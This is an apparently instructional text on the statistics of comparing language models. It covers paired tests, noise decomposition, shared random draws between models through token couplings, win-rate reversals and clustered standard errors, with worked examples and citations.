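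Graded scores need a different test, because one model can outscore the other by a little or a lot on each question. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, provides a permutation test that randomly flips the sign of each question's difference many times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. Another option is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws n questions at random from the original n, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference each time. Wang shows that for pass/fail scores, the bootstrap, the sign test and the paired standard error give nearly the same answer.

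### How noisy paired comparisons are in practice

Wang measured the noise in paired comparisons on many tests, using millions of question-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. For every pair of models that took the same test, Wang calculated the variance of the question-by-question differences. Where a model had answered each question several times, Wang also split this variance into question noise and answer noise. For example, each model answered each of the 500 maths problems in MATH500 about 1,000 times.

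With fewer answers per question, the split needs a correction. Suppose two identical models answer each question five times. Their true averages are equal on every question, so there is no paired question noise, but their observed averages usually differ by luck. Using the variance of these observed differences to estimate question noise would count answer noise as question noise. In Wang's check with five answers per question, omitting the correction led to a typical error of about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

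Wang found that the total noise in a paired comparison is easy to predict. If each model answers each question once and the models have an accuracy of about p, then

Var(d) ≈ p(1 − p).

This is also the variance of one model's score, so the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of either score. For two models that each solve about 60% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, so a lead of more than 4.3 points is significant. An unpaired test would require a lead of more than 6.1 points.

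Wang explains the rule with a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, in which a model's chance of success is close to 0 or 1 on most questions. The answer variance then averages p(1 − p) / 2. If two models have the same chance of success on each question, their scores differ only because of answer noise, and their average answer variances add up to p(1 − p).

The rule implies that an unpaired test needs twice as many questions as a paired one. Kotawala found a similar median ratio of 2.15 in 40 comparisons among five small open models on four benchmarks. The ratios ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 and closely followed the formula 1/(1 − ρ).

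Wang also found that answer noise usually exceeds question noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error from question noise was typically less than half the standard error from answer noise. Repeated answers are therefore much more useful for comparing models than for measuring one. On the LeetCode problems in the previous section, repetition helped little because most of the noise in a single score came from the questions. Pairing removes much of that question noise, and averaging several answers to each question then reduces the remaining answer noise.

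Suppose two models each answer 100 questions from the earlier population of easy and hard questions, and have almost the same chance of success on every question. With one answer per question, an unpaired test gives a standard error of 6.9 points for the difference. Pairing reduces it to 5.5, and using six answers per question without pairing reduces it to 4.8. Using both methods reduces it to 2.2.

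Wang gives similar figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 5.5 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

The last column gives the smallest observed difference that would be significant. The minimum detectable effect is larger, because a true difference of this size would reach significance only about half the time.

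The gain was larger still in a comparison of two training runs that started from the same saved model. Wang plotted their scores on SWE-bench Verified as training progressed. Run B stayed above run A throughout, but every point used the same 500 tasks, so the curves could not show question noise. An unpaired bootstrap often put A ahead. A paired analysis with one answer per task gave a z-score of 1.7, just short of significance. Averaging the results of five consecutive saved versions raised the z-score to 3.5.

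Wang's published data for these runs explain the improvement. Question noise contributed 1.8 points to the standard error of a single score, but only 0.22 points to the 1.9-point standard error of a paired difference. With so little question noise left, averaging five answers should multiply the z-score by nearly √5, or about 2.2. The observed z-score roughly doubled. The method assumes that the model changes little between consecutive versions.

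This result compares two particular training runs, so it doesn't show that B's training method is better. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, and on one test significant differences appeared more often than chance in the answers and questions would explain. On HellaSwag they appeared less often. Wang's measurements also all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the rule of thumb may not hold for other kinds of score.

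A significant difference can also be unimportant. In another of Wang's examples, A has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true/false questions correctly and B has a 61% chance. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is 7 points, so the test would rarely detect the difference. With enough answers per question, it would almost certainly show that B is better. But if each model answered many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score 100%.

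### Separate error bars and the Llama 3 report

Many developers publish scores without any measure of uncertainty. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, was an early exception. For many of its benchmark scores, it gave a 95% confidence interval of

S ± 1.96 × √(S(1 − S) / N),

where S is the score and N the number of questions. On HumanEval, Llama 3 8B scored 37.2 ± 7.4 and its competitor Mistral 7B scored 30.5 ± 7.0.

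Readers often call a difference significant only if such intervals don't overlap. For these two models, that rule would require a lead of 14.4 points, the sum of the two margins. The correct unpaired test requires √(7.4² + 7.0²) = 10.2 points, and a paired test would require about 7.4 by Wang's rule. The lead of 6.7 points falls short of all three. A paired analysis with repeated answers might have found a significant difference, since its threshold on HumanEval is between 2 and 4 points.

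Two methods' scores can differ greatly even when their intervals overlap. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares ways of using a model to turn written instructions into workflows. Each method's score was uncertain by 15 to 25 points in either direction, yet a paired test found a highly significant gain of 24.3 points for one method with GPT-5.3-chat. The test treated all 635 rules as independent, but rules from the same scenario may not be, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests.

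Wang objects that intervals like Meta's add no information, because a reader can calculate them from the score and the number of questions. Miller recommends publishing the difference between each pair of models with its paired standard error, confidence interval and correlation. Given the correlation and the two separate standard errors, a reader can calculate

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ SE_A SE_B).

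### Where pairing helps little

A paired test needs each model's result on each question, but developers often publish only averages. Chandrahas therefore had to use unpaired tests to reanalyse the Llama 3 report's scores for nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After a correction for multiple comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. That lead is 2.2 standard errors in an unpaired test but would be about 3.1 in a paired test by Wang's rule, so question-level data might have shown it to be significant.

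The gain from pairing also depends on whether the models tend to get the same questions wrong. Kotawala compared neighbouring models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found correlations from 0.45 to 0.99. The second and third models differed by 1.7 points with a correlation of 0.93, so a paired test would need about 780 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The fifth and sixth differed by 1.9 points, but their correlation was only 0.45, so the test would need about 5,800 questions. If the correlation were negative, the paired standard error would be larger than the unpaired one, and the unpaired test would overstate the evidence.

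Answer noise limits the correlation too. If two copies of the same model sample their answers independently, their scores have a correlation of Var(x) / Var(s), which is 0.09 / 0.24 = 0.375 in the population of easy and hard questions. With six answers per question, the correlation rises to 0.78. On multiple-choice tests, models that mostly guess also have low correlations, and Wang found that comparisons between such models were nearly as noisy as unpaired ones.

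A paired standard error applies to the difference between two specific models, so pairing cannot give each model on a leaderboard its own error bar. Some leaderboards instead show the uncertainty in each model's difference from a fixed baseline. Suppose models B and C each differ in correctness from baseline A on 150 of 500 questions but differ from each other on only ten. The standard error is about 2.4 points for each model's difference from A, but about 0.6 for the difference between B and C. If B is correct on nine of those ten questions, its lead of 1.6 points over C is significant, but error bars based on A would make the two look indistinguishable.

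Wang found few such surprises when models answered each question once, so a typical error bar for each level of accuracy is a reasonable guide. But that error bar can be far too wide when the two models are near-copies of each other. For Kotawala's pair with a correlation of 0.99, Wang's rule would overstate the standard error by a factor of about seven.

### Before-and-after tests of one model

Pairing works the same way when A and B are one model before and after a change. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests how often models adopt false answers, gave five models the same 902 items under different prompts. McNemar's tests showed that each model adopted significantly fewer false answers with the "Verify" prompt than with the "Passage-first" prompt.

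The safety team in the first section could not benefit from pairing, because it tested only one scenario and so had no question noise to remove. Pairing individual runs would not help either, because runs before the fix don't correspond to particular runs after it. If the team tested many scenarios, it could compare the two versions on each one.

An unchanged model also produces fixes and breaks when it is retested, so a list of them should not be read as a list of the change's effects. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) retested models on the same items. In one set of 18 flawed items, Opus 5 rejected nine in the first run and eight in the second, but it gave the same verdict on only 11 items. It stopped rejecting four and started rejecting three others, with no change to the model.

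Retesting only the failures is therefore misleading. Opus 5 rejected nine items in the first run, but only five of those nine in the second. If rejection had been the misbehaviour and a team had applied a useless fix between the runs, retesting those nine items would have made the fix appear to remove almost half of the problem. Retesting all 18 would have shown that four items improved and three got worse. A team that wants to concentrate on past failures should run both the old and the new version on them again.

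When a change has little effect on a model, almost all of the noise in the paired differences comes from random variation in the answers to each scenario. Sampling more answers per scenario can then keep reducing the standard error, and using the same random draws for both versions may reduce it further.

### More than two models

With six models there are 15 possible pairs, and testing each one separately increases the risk of a false positive. Repeated-measures analysis of variance begins with a single test of whether the models differ at all. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, writes the score of model m on question i as

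s_i,m = μ + α_m + δ_i + γ_i,m,

where μ is the overall average, α_m is how far model m is above or below it, δ_i is how easy question i is for all the models, and γ_i,m is the remaining noise. The test compares the variation between models with this remaining noise. For M models and n questions, the statistic is

F = [n Σ_m (s̄_m − s̄)² / (M − 1)] / [Σ_i Σ_m (s_i,m − s̄_i − s̄_m + s̄)² / ((n − 1)(M − 1))],

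where s̄_m is a model's average, s̄_i a question's average and s̄ the overall average. If the models are equally good, F is about 1 on average. Subtracting s̄_i removes the difficulty of each question, as pairing does. With two models, F is the square of the paired test statistic, so in the example with 500 questions it is about 6.7.

Mandujano Reyes applied the test to six small open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. The test gave an F statistic of 4.45 (p = 0.0005), compared with 2.90 (p = 0.013) for an analysis that ignored which scores belonged to the same question. Pass/fail scores don't fit the usual assumptions of analysis of variance, so Mandujano Reyes also used the Friedman test, which ranks the models on each question, and got the same p-value, 0.0005.

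The single test does not identify which models differ. In separate paired tests, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly, and three still did after correction for multiple comparisons. Pairing reduced the standard error of a typical difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but the number of significant pairs before correction was five with or without it.

The analysis gains this precision only if it specifies which scores share a question. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a related statistical model that grouped scores by subject alone, and its standard errors were close to the unpaired ones. Adding the individual questions lowered them to the paired level. The basic method also pools the remaining noise across all models, so its standard error can be inaccurate when comparing two nearly identical models in a varied group. A paired standard error calculated from those two models alone is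 more reliable.

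## Sharing random numbers between the systems compared

An evaluator who controls the sampling software can reduce the answer noise that remains after pairing by using the same random draws for both models. If a draw that helps one model usually helps the other, much of this noise cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other.

The method comes from computer simulation, where researchers call it common random numbers. Suppose a bank simulates two queue layouts. If each simulation generates its own customers, one layout may look better only because fewer people happened to arrive. The difference in waiting time mostly reflects the layouts if both simulations use the same customers, with the same arrival times and requests. Kleijnen wrote about such methods in 1975, and recent papers on language models still cite Glasserman and Yao's *Some guidelines and guarantees for common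 random numbers* (1992).

### What sharing draws adds to pairing

As before, let x be a model's average score on a question and ε the luck of a particular attempt. The covariance between two models' scores then has two parts:

Cov(s_A, s_B) = Cov(x_A, x_B) + E[Cov(ε_A, ε_B)].

The term Cov(x_A, x_B) comes from sharing the questions, and ordinary pairing already uses it. The other term is the covariance between the sampling noise in the two models' scores on the same question, averaged over questions. It is zero when the models sample independently, and sharing random numbers can make it positive.

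Suppose model A answers a question correctly with probability 0.6 and model B with probability 0.7. With independent draws, the variance of the difference between their scores is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. Let a single random number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, determine both answers, so that A is right when u is below 0.6 and B is right when u is below 0.7. Each model keeps its success rate, but the results differ only when u falls between 0.6 and 0.7. The difference, A minus B, is −1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.09. With 100 runs of each model, the standard error falls from 6.7 percentage points to 3.0, and the evaluator needs a fifth as many runs for the same precision.

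Sharing draws can also increase the variance. If A were right when u is below 0.6 and B were right when u is above 0.3, a draw that helped one model would often hurt the other, and the variance would rise to 0.69.

The earlier population of easy and hard questions illustrates both parts of the covariance. Suppose we compare two identical copies of the model that gets 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right. The variance per question is 0.48 if the copies answer different questions and 0.30 if they answer the same questions with independent draws. If they also share their draws, the variance is zero because they give identical answers.

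### Three ways to share a draw between tokens

A language model makes a new draw for every token and chooses among many thousands of options. The evaluator needs a coupling, which is a way of drawing outputs from two systems jointly that leaves each system's own output distribution unchanged. Suppose the next token has three options:

| Token | Probability in A | Probability in B | Stretch of the line in A | Stretch of the line in B |
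|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.4 |
| "no" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| "perhaps" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 |

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two distributions p and q are:

TV = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|.

The total variation distance is the amount of probability that has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is 0.1, because B's probability is 0.1 lower than A's for "yes" and 0.1 higher for "perhaps".

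Inverse-transform sampling divides the line from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, each as long as the token's probability, then draws a number u and picks the token whose stretch contains it. If both models use u = 0.45, A picks "yes" and B picks "no". Both give "no" the same probability, but B's stretch for "no" starts earlier because its stretch for "yes" is shorter. The models pick the same token when u falls where their stretches for that token overlap, which happens 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 80% of the time. With independent draws, they would match only 35% of the time.

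*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) explains that inverse-transform sampling minimises the variance of a difference when the outcomes have an order and both scores rise along it. The single question with u had such an order, from wrong to right. The order of tokens in a vocabulary is arbitrary, however, so the shifted boundaries can cause frequent mismatches. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) calculated the agreement for artificial distributions with a TV of 0.18 and between 32 and 100,000 tokens. It ranged from 63% down to 0.4%, whereas the best possible coupling would have given 82% in every case.

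Gumbel-max sampling avoids the shifting boundaries by giving each token its own random number u_k. The software calculates −ln(u_k) / p_k for each token and picks the token with the smallest value. These values behave like waiting times: a likely token tends to arrive early, and token k arrives first with probability exactly p_k. (The name comes from an equivalent version that adds noise from a Gumbel distribution to ln p_k and picks the largest sum.)

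Suppose the random numbers for "yes", "no" and "perhaps" are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. A's waiting times are 1.39, 1.70 and 6.02, so it picks "yes". B's are 1.73, 1.70 and 4.01, so it picks "no". This switch is possible only because "no" is more likely relative to "yes" in B than in A. In general, with Gumbel-max sampling, B can pick a different word from A only if that word's probability relative to A's pick is higher in B than in A.

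Both models pick token j if −ln(u_j) is smaller than −ln(u_i) / max(p_i/p_j, q_i/q_j) for every other token i. From the properties of waiting times, Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2025), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, derive the total probability of a match:

Pr(same token) = Σ_j 1 / Σ_i max(p_i/p_j, q_i/q_j),

where j runs over the tokens that both models can produce. In the example, this comes to 87%.

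Maximal coupling gives the highest possible probability of a match. The software draws a token from A's distribution, and B keeps it with probability min(1, q_k/p_k). Otherwise, B draws a replacement from the tokens more likely in B than in A, with probability proportional to q_k − p_k. In the example, B always keeps "no" and "perhaps". It keeps "yes" four times in five and otherwise switches to "perhaps", which preserves B's probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The models match with probability 1 − TV, which is 90% here. No coupling can do better, because the models can't both pick token k more often than the smaller of p_k and q_k, and these minimums add up to 1 − TV.

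Maximal coupling requires both models' probabilities at the moment of the draw. With Gumbel-max sampling, an evaluator can test A today and B next month, provided both runs use the same random numbers. Daliri and colleagues prove that the probability of a match is then at least

(1 − TV) / (1 + TV),

or 82% in the example. Inverse-transform sampling has no such guarantee, and its 80% falls below this bound.

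No method that lets each model sample without knowing the other's probabilities can improve on this bound for every pair of distributions. Daliri and colleagues give a short proof for a TV of 0.5. In their example, three models each choose evenly between two of three tokens, with a different token missing from each. No token is available to all three models, so at most one of the three pairs can match on any draw. At least one pair must therefore match no more than a third of the time, which is (1 − 0.5) / (1 + 0.5). Maximal coupling would make that pair match half the time. Gumbel-max sampling often came close to the maximum match rate on next-token probabilities from two Gemma models of very different sizes.

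### How fast long outputs diverge

Small differences between models add up over a long response. Suppose the TV is 0.02 at every token for as long as the two texts agree. The probability that they are still identical is then:

| Tokens | Maximal coupling | Gumbel-max, guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 96% |
| 10 | 82% | 67% |
| 50 | 36% | 14% |
| 100 | 13% | 2% |

Once the texts differ, the models respond to different contexts, and later draws usually have much less in common.

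In *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) measured this divergence between two decoding rules applied to the same model. A decoding rule such as top-p removes unlikely tokens before the draw. Most such rules keep the most likely tokens and differ only in where they cut the list, so one rule's list always contains the other's. This makes maximal coupling easy. The software draws a token from the longer list, and if that token is also on the shorter list, both rules use it.

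With Qwen3-1.7B on 200 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, 73% of the pairs diverged within 256 tokens and 93.5% within 1,024. They diverged more slowly than in the table, where a constant TV of 0.02 would leave fewer than 1% of pairs identical after 256 tokens. With a model that reasons at length on harder competition problems, the calculated probability of divergence within 1,024 tokens was 99.9%.

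Sharing draws still reduced the variance of the difference between the two rules in the GSM8K test, by a factor of 3.8 compared with pairing by question alone. For two other pairs of rules, the factor was only 1.3. Pairs of texts that never diverge have a difference of exactly zero, and texts that diverge can still reach the same answer. In this test, the model also kept writing after it had answered, so some of the divergence came too late to affect the score. The gain is hard to measure precisely. The pair of rules that gave a factor of 3.8 with five seeds gave factors between 1.2 and 2.1 in single runs with four sizes of Qwen3.

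### Measured savings between different models

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, tested Gumbel-max sampling on Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They gave the models the college computer science questions from MMLU and told them to reply with a single letter. Each model answered every question ten times, with a different seed each time. They then drew samples of various sizes from these results and compared the estimated difference between the models with the difference in the full data. To reach an error of about 3.4 points, they needed 40% fewer samples when the models shared random numbers than when each model's were drawn independently.

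Sharing random numbers saved up to 75% of samples for the most similar models. The models tested included compressed versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which store its numbers with less precision. For very different models, the correlation was essentially zero and sharing draws made no difference. The same pattern appeared in a family of eight Qwen models. Sharing saved at least 10% of samples for about 40% of pairs on the computer science questions, 61% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval's programming problems.

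For single-letter answers, exact token probabilities would remove the answer noise completely, so the MMLU result mainly shows that sharing draws can work. In the GSM8K test, the models had to reply with a number and no reasoning. HumanEval requires whole programs, so it is closer to the long outputs for which evaluators can't calculate exact probabilities. Two thirds of pairs gained less than 10% on HumanEval. Sharing draws therefore looks most useful for comparing a model with a slightly changed version of itself. It requires no extra computation, so an evaluator who can already control the draws loses little by trying it.

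### An error in the published variance formula

Corvelo Benz and colleagues state the benefit as a general formula, their Proposition 1. In the notation used here, it is

Var(d, independent draws) = Var(d, shared draws) + 2 Cov(s_A, s_B),

where the covariance is the one under shared draws and both models answer the same randomly chosen question. This counts the entire covariance as a benefit of sharing draws, although part of it comes from sharing the question and is present with independent draws too. The correct formula is

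Var(d, independent draws) = Var(d, shared draws) + 2 E[Cov(ε_A, ε_B)].

The two identical copies from the earlier example confirm the problem. With shared draws, the difference between their scores has zero variance and the covariance is 0.24. The printed formula therefore gives a variance of 0.48 for independent draws. The true value is 0.30, and 0.48 is the variance when the copies answer different questions.

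The proof mistakenly replaces the average product of the two scores under independent draws with the product of their averages. This step is valid for a fixed question, where the draws are the only source of variation, but not across questions of varying difficulty, because both scores tend to be high on easy questions and low on hard ones.

The error does not undermine the main results. The paper's proof that sharing always helps on two-option questions uses the correct quantity, the within-question covariance averaged over questions. The reported savings are measurements and don't rely on the formula. But anyone who uses the printed formula to plan an evaluation would overestimate the benefit of sharing draws.

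### Why win rates change

Sharing random draws between two models doesn't change the expected difference between their average scores, because each model's expected score depends only on its own output distribution, which stays the same. Sharing can change the expected win rate, the share of comparisons in which one model's response beats the other's, because that depends on which responses the evaluator pairs.

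In the example with success rates of 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, suppose a correct answer beats a wrong one and all other pairs are ties. With independent draws, B wins 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of the time and A wins 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. With the shared number u, B wins 10% of the time and A never wins. B's lead is 10 points in both cases, but sharing removes the wins that came from one model being lucky while the other was unlucky.

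With three or more models, this can reverse a ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two equally common questions, in which each model's win rate is its average over the two opponents:

| Model | Success on question 1 | Success on question 2 | Average success | Win rate, independent draws | Win rate, shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 70% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
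| 2 | 48% | 90% | 69% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Model 1 comes last with independent draws and first with shared draws. The two rankings would still differ with more data, because they are based on exact probabilities. Every model fails question 1 at least half the time, so that question produces many lucky wins, and models 2 and 3 get more of them than model 1.

Shared draws give the same ranking as average success here. Independent draws also give that ranking if the evaluator subtracts losses from wins or counts a tie as half a win. For pass/fail scores, wins minus losses equals the difference in average success under any coupling. With more than two levels of quality, these quantities may differ.

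The effect also appeared in a test with 500 real user prompts and GPT-4o as the judge. With independent draws, the 8-billion-parameter Llama and a compressed version of it shared first place, with win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared draws, these fell to 36.7% and 35.6%, and only the original model ranked first. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that an advantage under independent draws may be an artefact of randomness. The ordinary win rate still correctly describes how often users would prefer one product's response to another's, because separate products sample their responses independently. Evaluators who publish win rates from shared draws should say so, because the figures are not comparable with ordinary ones.

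### More than two versions, and fewer responses to score

Developers often compare several versions of a model at once. Gumbel-max sampling extends easily to any number of versions, since they can all use the same random numbers. Maximal coupling is harder to extend beyond two. In the earlier example of three models that each lack one token, any two models could match half the time if only those two were coupled. When all three are sampled together, only one pair can match at once, so the three pairs can't all match half the time.

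Wen (2026), in *Fast A/B/n Testing*, solves this problem by connecting the versions in a tree, in which every version except the starting one has a single parent. The software draws the starting version's output and then couples each version maximally with its parent. If a version's output matches its parent's in the same situation, the two share one result, such as a user's click or a human rating. The number of results needed over T rounds is

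N = T + (total number of mismatches between versions and their parents).

If four versions run for 1,000 rounds and each of the three links between them has a mismatch in 10% of rounds, the test needs 1,300 results, compared with 4,000 for separate tests. Wen proves that each version still behaves exactly as it would in a test of its own, even if it learns from the results. Sharing random numbers saves few results when the versions rarely choose the same output.

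A result that both versions share also cancels from the difference between them, so an evaluator who needs only the difference may not have to score it. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) applies this in a method called CAFA, which collects all the responses before scoring any. CAFA gives each response from the new version a weight of +1 and each response from the old version a weight of −1, adds up the weights of identical texts, and skips scoring any text whose total is zero.

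For example, suppose an evaluator makes three paired draws for one prompt:

| Draw | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | P |
| 2 | Q | R |
| 3 | R | S |

Scoring each distinct text once would produce four scores. The average difference requires only two of them, since P and R cancel and leave (S − Q) / 3. The standard error also requires R's score, which affects the differences in draws 2 and 3 even though it cancels from their sum.

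The saving depends on how often the versions produce identical responses, which they almost never do with independent draws. Zhang and colleagues tested coupling whole responses, where each updated version either copies the original model's complete response or draws a different one. For updates of a small Qwen model, this coupling let CAFA remove 56% of the scores that remained after eliminating duplicates, compared with 4% when the models shared draws token by token. For SmolLM2, another small model, the figures were 91% and 40%. Coupling whole responses requires knowing the probability of each complete response under both models, and generating the replacements takes extra computing time.

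The saving shrinks as training changes the model. In reinforcement learning runs with a Qwen model, CAFA removed 60–80% of scores when comparing the original with the model after 10 training steps, but only 6–7% after 250 steps. In a comparison of three checkpoints with the original, coupling and CAFA together reached a typical standard error of 0.04 on a ten-point scale at about half the cost of independent sampling. Zhang and colleagues chose that threshold after seeing the results. Skipping scores alone reduced the cost by about 2%, so most of the saving came from the lower noise. An evaluator who also wants the original model's average score must score every distinct response.

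### Agents and image generators

Agents diverge more completely than chatbots. After one different action, two agents see different files or search results, and one may take more steps. A random number generator normally produces its numbers in order, so one extra step would give the agents different numbers for the rest of the run. Mahale avoids this by calculating each random number from the run, the step and the repetition, so that step 12 gets the same draw in both runs whatever happened before it.

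Mahale also shows how sharing draws can mislead an evaluator who studies a single run. In one of his examples, an agent retrieves a value of 0 or 1, and a later tool call copies the value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the two values. If the evaluator changes the retrieved value from 0 to 1 and keeps the later draw fixed, the outcome rises from 0 to 1 in 90% of runs. In the other 10%, the tool call reverses the value and the outcome stays at 0.5. An evaluator who saw only one of those runs would wrongly conclude that the retrieval has no effect, so evaluators should average over many draws.

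Mahale tested these ideas on artificial distributions and toy examples, not on language models. Corvelo Benz, Khanbayov and Zhang and their colleagues all measured savings only on single responses. It is therefore uncertain how much sharing draws would help with long agent tasks, but the gain would probably often be small because long outputs diverge quickly.

Random numbers are easy to share between image generators, because most of a generator's randomness can come from its starting noise. If two versions of a generator start from the same noise with the same prompt, their pictures often have a similar composition. An evaluator can then compare the pictures in pairs, so noise that produces poor pictures in both versions lowers both scores.

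*Cord* (2026), which studies text models that fill in masked words, proves that if an evaluator picks two settings of a system at random, sharing the randomness u between them reduces the variance of their difference in score by 2 Var(m(u)), where m(u) is the average score for u. The reduction is large when some starting noise is good for most settings and some is bad, because m(u) then varies a lot. Sharing u can't increase the variance in this case, but it could when comparing two particular systems, because they may respond to the same noise in opposite ways.

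### Practical limits

Sharing draws between tokens requires the two models to use the same or nearly the same tokens. Corvelo Benz and colleagues handled small differences by giving any token missing from one model's vocabulary a probability of zero in that model. But models from different developers often split text quite differently. An evaluator could in principle convert both models to work with single characters, but the available methods use approximations that might change the models' performance.

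The evaluator also needs control over the sampling or access to the models' token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not provide. A seed setting helps only if both models' software turns the same seed into the same draws for the same tokens. A developer comparing two versions of its own model can usually meet these conditions.

Even with full control, a fixed seed may not reproduce an output, because a different batch size, chip or software version can slightly change a model's calculations. Khanbayov and Kurban processed one request at a time to avoid this problem. Another solution is to use software that gives the same result for every batch size. An evaluator can measure any remaining variation by running an unchanged model twice with the same draws and counting how often the results differ.

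These accidental differences make the random variation in the two models' results less correlated. This reduces precision but doesn't usually bias the average difference, and a standard error calculated from the observed differences will include the lost precision. The problem is more serious when somebody reruns a single case to check whether one change caused a failure, because the unchanged model might also have given a different result on a rerun.

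Fixing one seed for the whole evaluation makes a result easier to repeat but no more accurate, since that seed may happen to give one model an advantage. The evaluator should therefore use several seeds, and should also use different draws for each question. If every question reused the same random numbers, a draw that made the letter A more likely would do so throughout the test, and the usual standard error, which treats the questions as independent, could be much too small.

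## Clustered standard errors for results that are not independent

Results can depend on each other because they come from the same task, as well as because questions share random numbers. For example, an evaluator who runs an agent 100 times on each of ten tasks gets 1,000 results. If the ten tasks happen to be easy, all 1,000 results are inflated, and more runs of the same tasks will not reveal the bias.

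Suppose the tasks come from the earlier population of easy and hard questions, with question noise of 0.09 and answer noise of 0.15. With ten random tasks and 100 runs of each, the variance of the average is 0.09/10 + 0.15/1,000 = 0.00915, which gives a standard error of 9.6 points. The usual formula for 1,000 independent results gives 1.5 points. An evaluator who used it would report a confidence interval of about plus or minus 3 points, when the correct interval is about plus or minus 19.

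### The clustered standard error

A cluster is a group of results that tend to rise and fall together, such as the runs of one task. Miller gives this standard error for an average score when the data come in clusters:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_i,c − s̄)(s_j,c − s̄) ).

SE is the ordinary standard error, n the total number of results, s_i,c the score on result i in cluster c, and s̄ the overall average. The triple sum covers every pair of different results in the same cluster. A pair adds to the sum if both scores are above average or both are below, and subtracts if one is above and the other below. The sum leaves out pairs from different clusters because the formula assumes that clusters are independent.

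A shorter version gives the same answer if SE² is the sum of squared deviations divided by n². Add up the deviations within each cluster, square each total, and sum the squares:

SE_clustered = (1/n) √( Σ_c (Σ_i (s_i,c − s̄))² ).

Suppose a model answers three questions on each of four passages and gets half of the 12 right:

| Passage | Marks | Sum of deviations from 0.5 | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
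| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | −1.5 | 2.25 |

The squares add up to 5, so the clustered standard error is √5 / 12, or 18.6 points. The 12 individual squared deviations are 0.25 each and add up to 3, so the ordinary standard error is √3 / 12, or 14.4 points. The difference between 5 and 3 comes from the pairs. Passages 1 and 4 contribute 1.5 each because their marks all agree, and passages 2 and 3 contribute −0.5 each.

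### Design effect and effective sample size

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters. For repeated runs of tasks, it is Var(x) / Var(s), or 0.375 in the example with ten tasks.

If each result has variance V, the sum of m results in a cluster has m variances of V and m(m − 1) covariances of ρV. The total is mV × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The factor by which clustering multiplies the variance is therefore

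design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and the effective sample size is n divided by the design effect. The formula is exact for clusters of equal size. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a confidence interval widens by the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes it about 22% wider.

Even a small correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for clusters of ten and 3.4 for clusters of 25. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, 120 prompts received 20 answers each. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9 and the 2,400 answers gave about as much precision as 407 independent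 ones.

For the ten tasks, extra runs soon stop helping:

| Runs per task | Total runs | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 2.5 | 20 | 11.0 |
| 20 | 200 | 8.1 | 25 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 38.1 | 26 | 9.6 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | – | 27 | 9.5 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of clusters divided by the intraclass correlation ρ. One run on each of 100 tasks would give a standard error of 4.9 points, about half the standard error from 1,000 runs of ten tasks.

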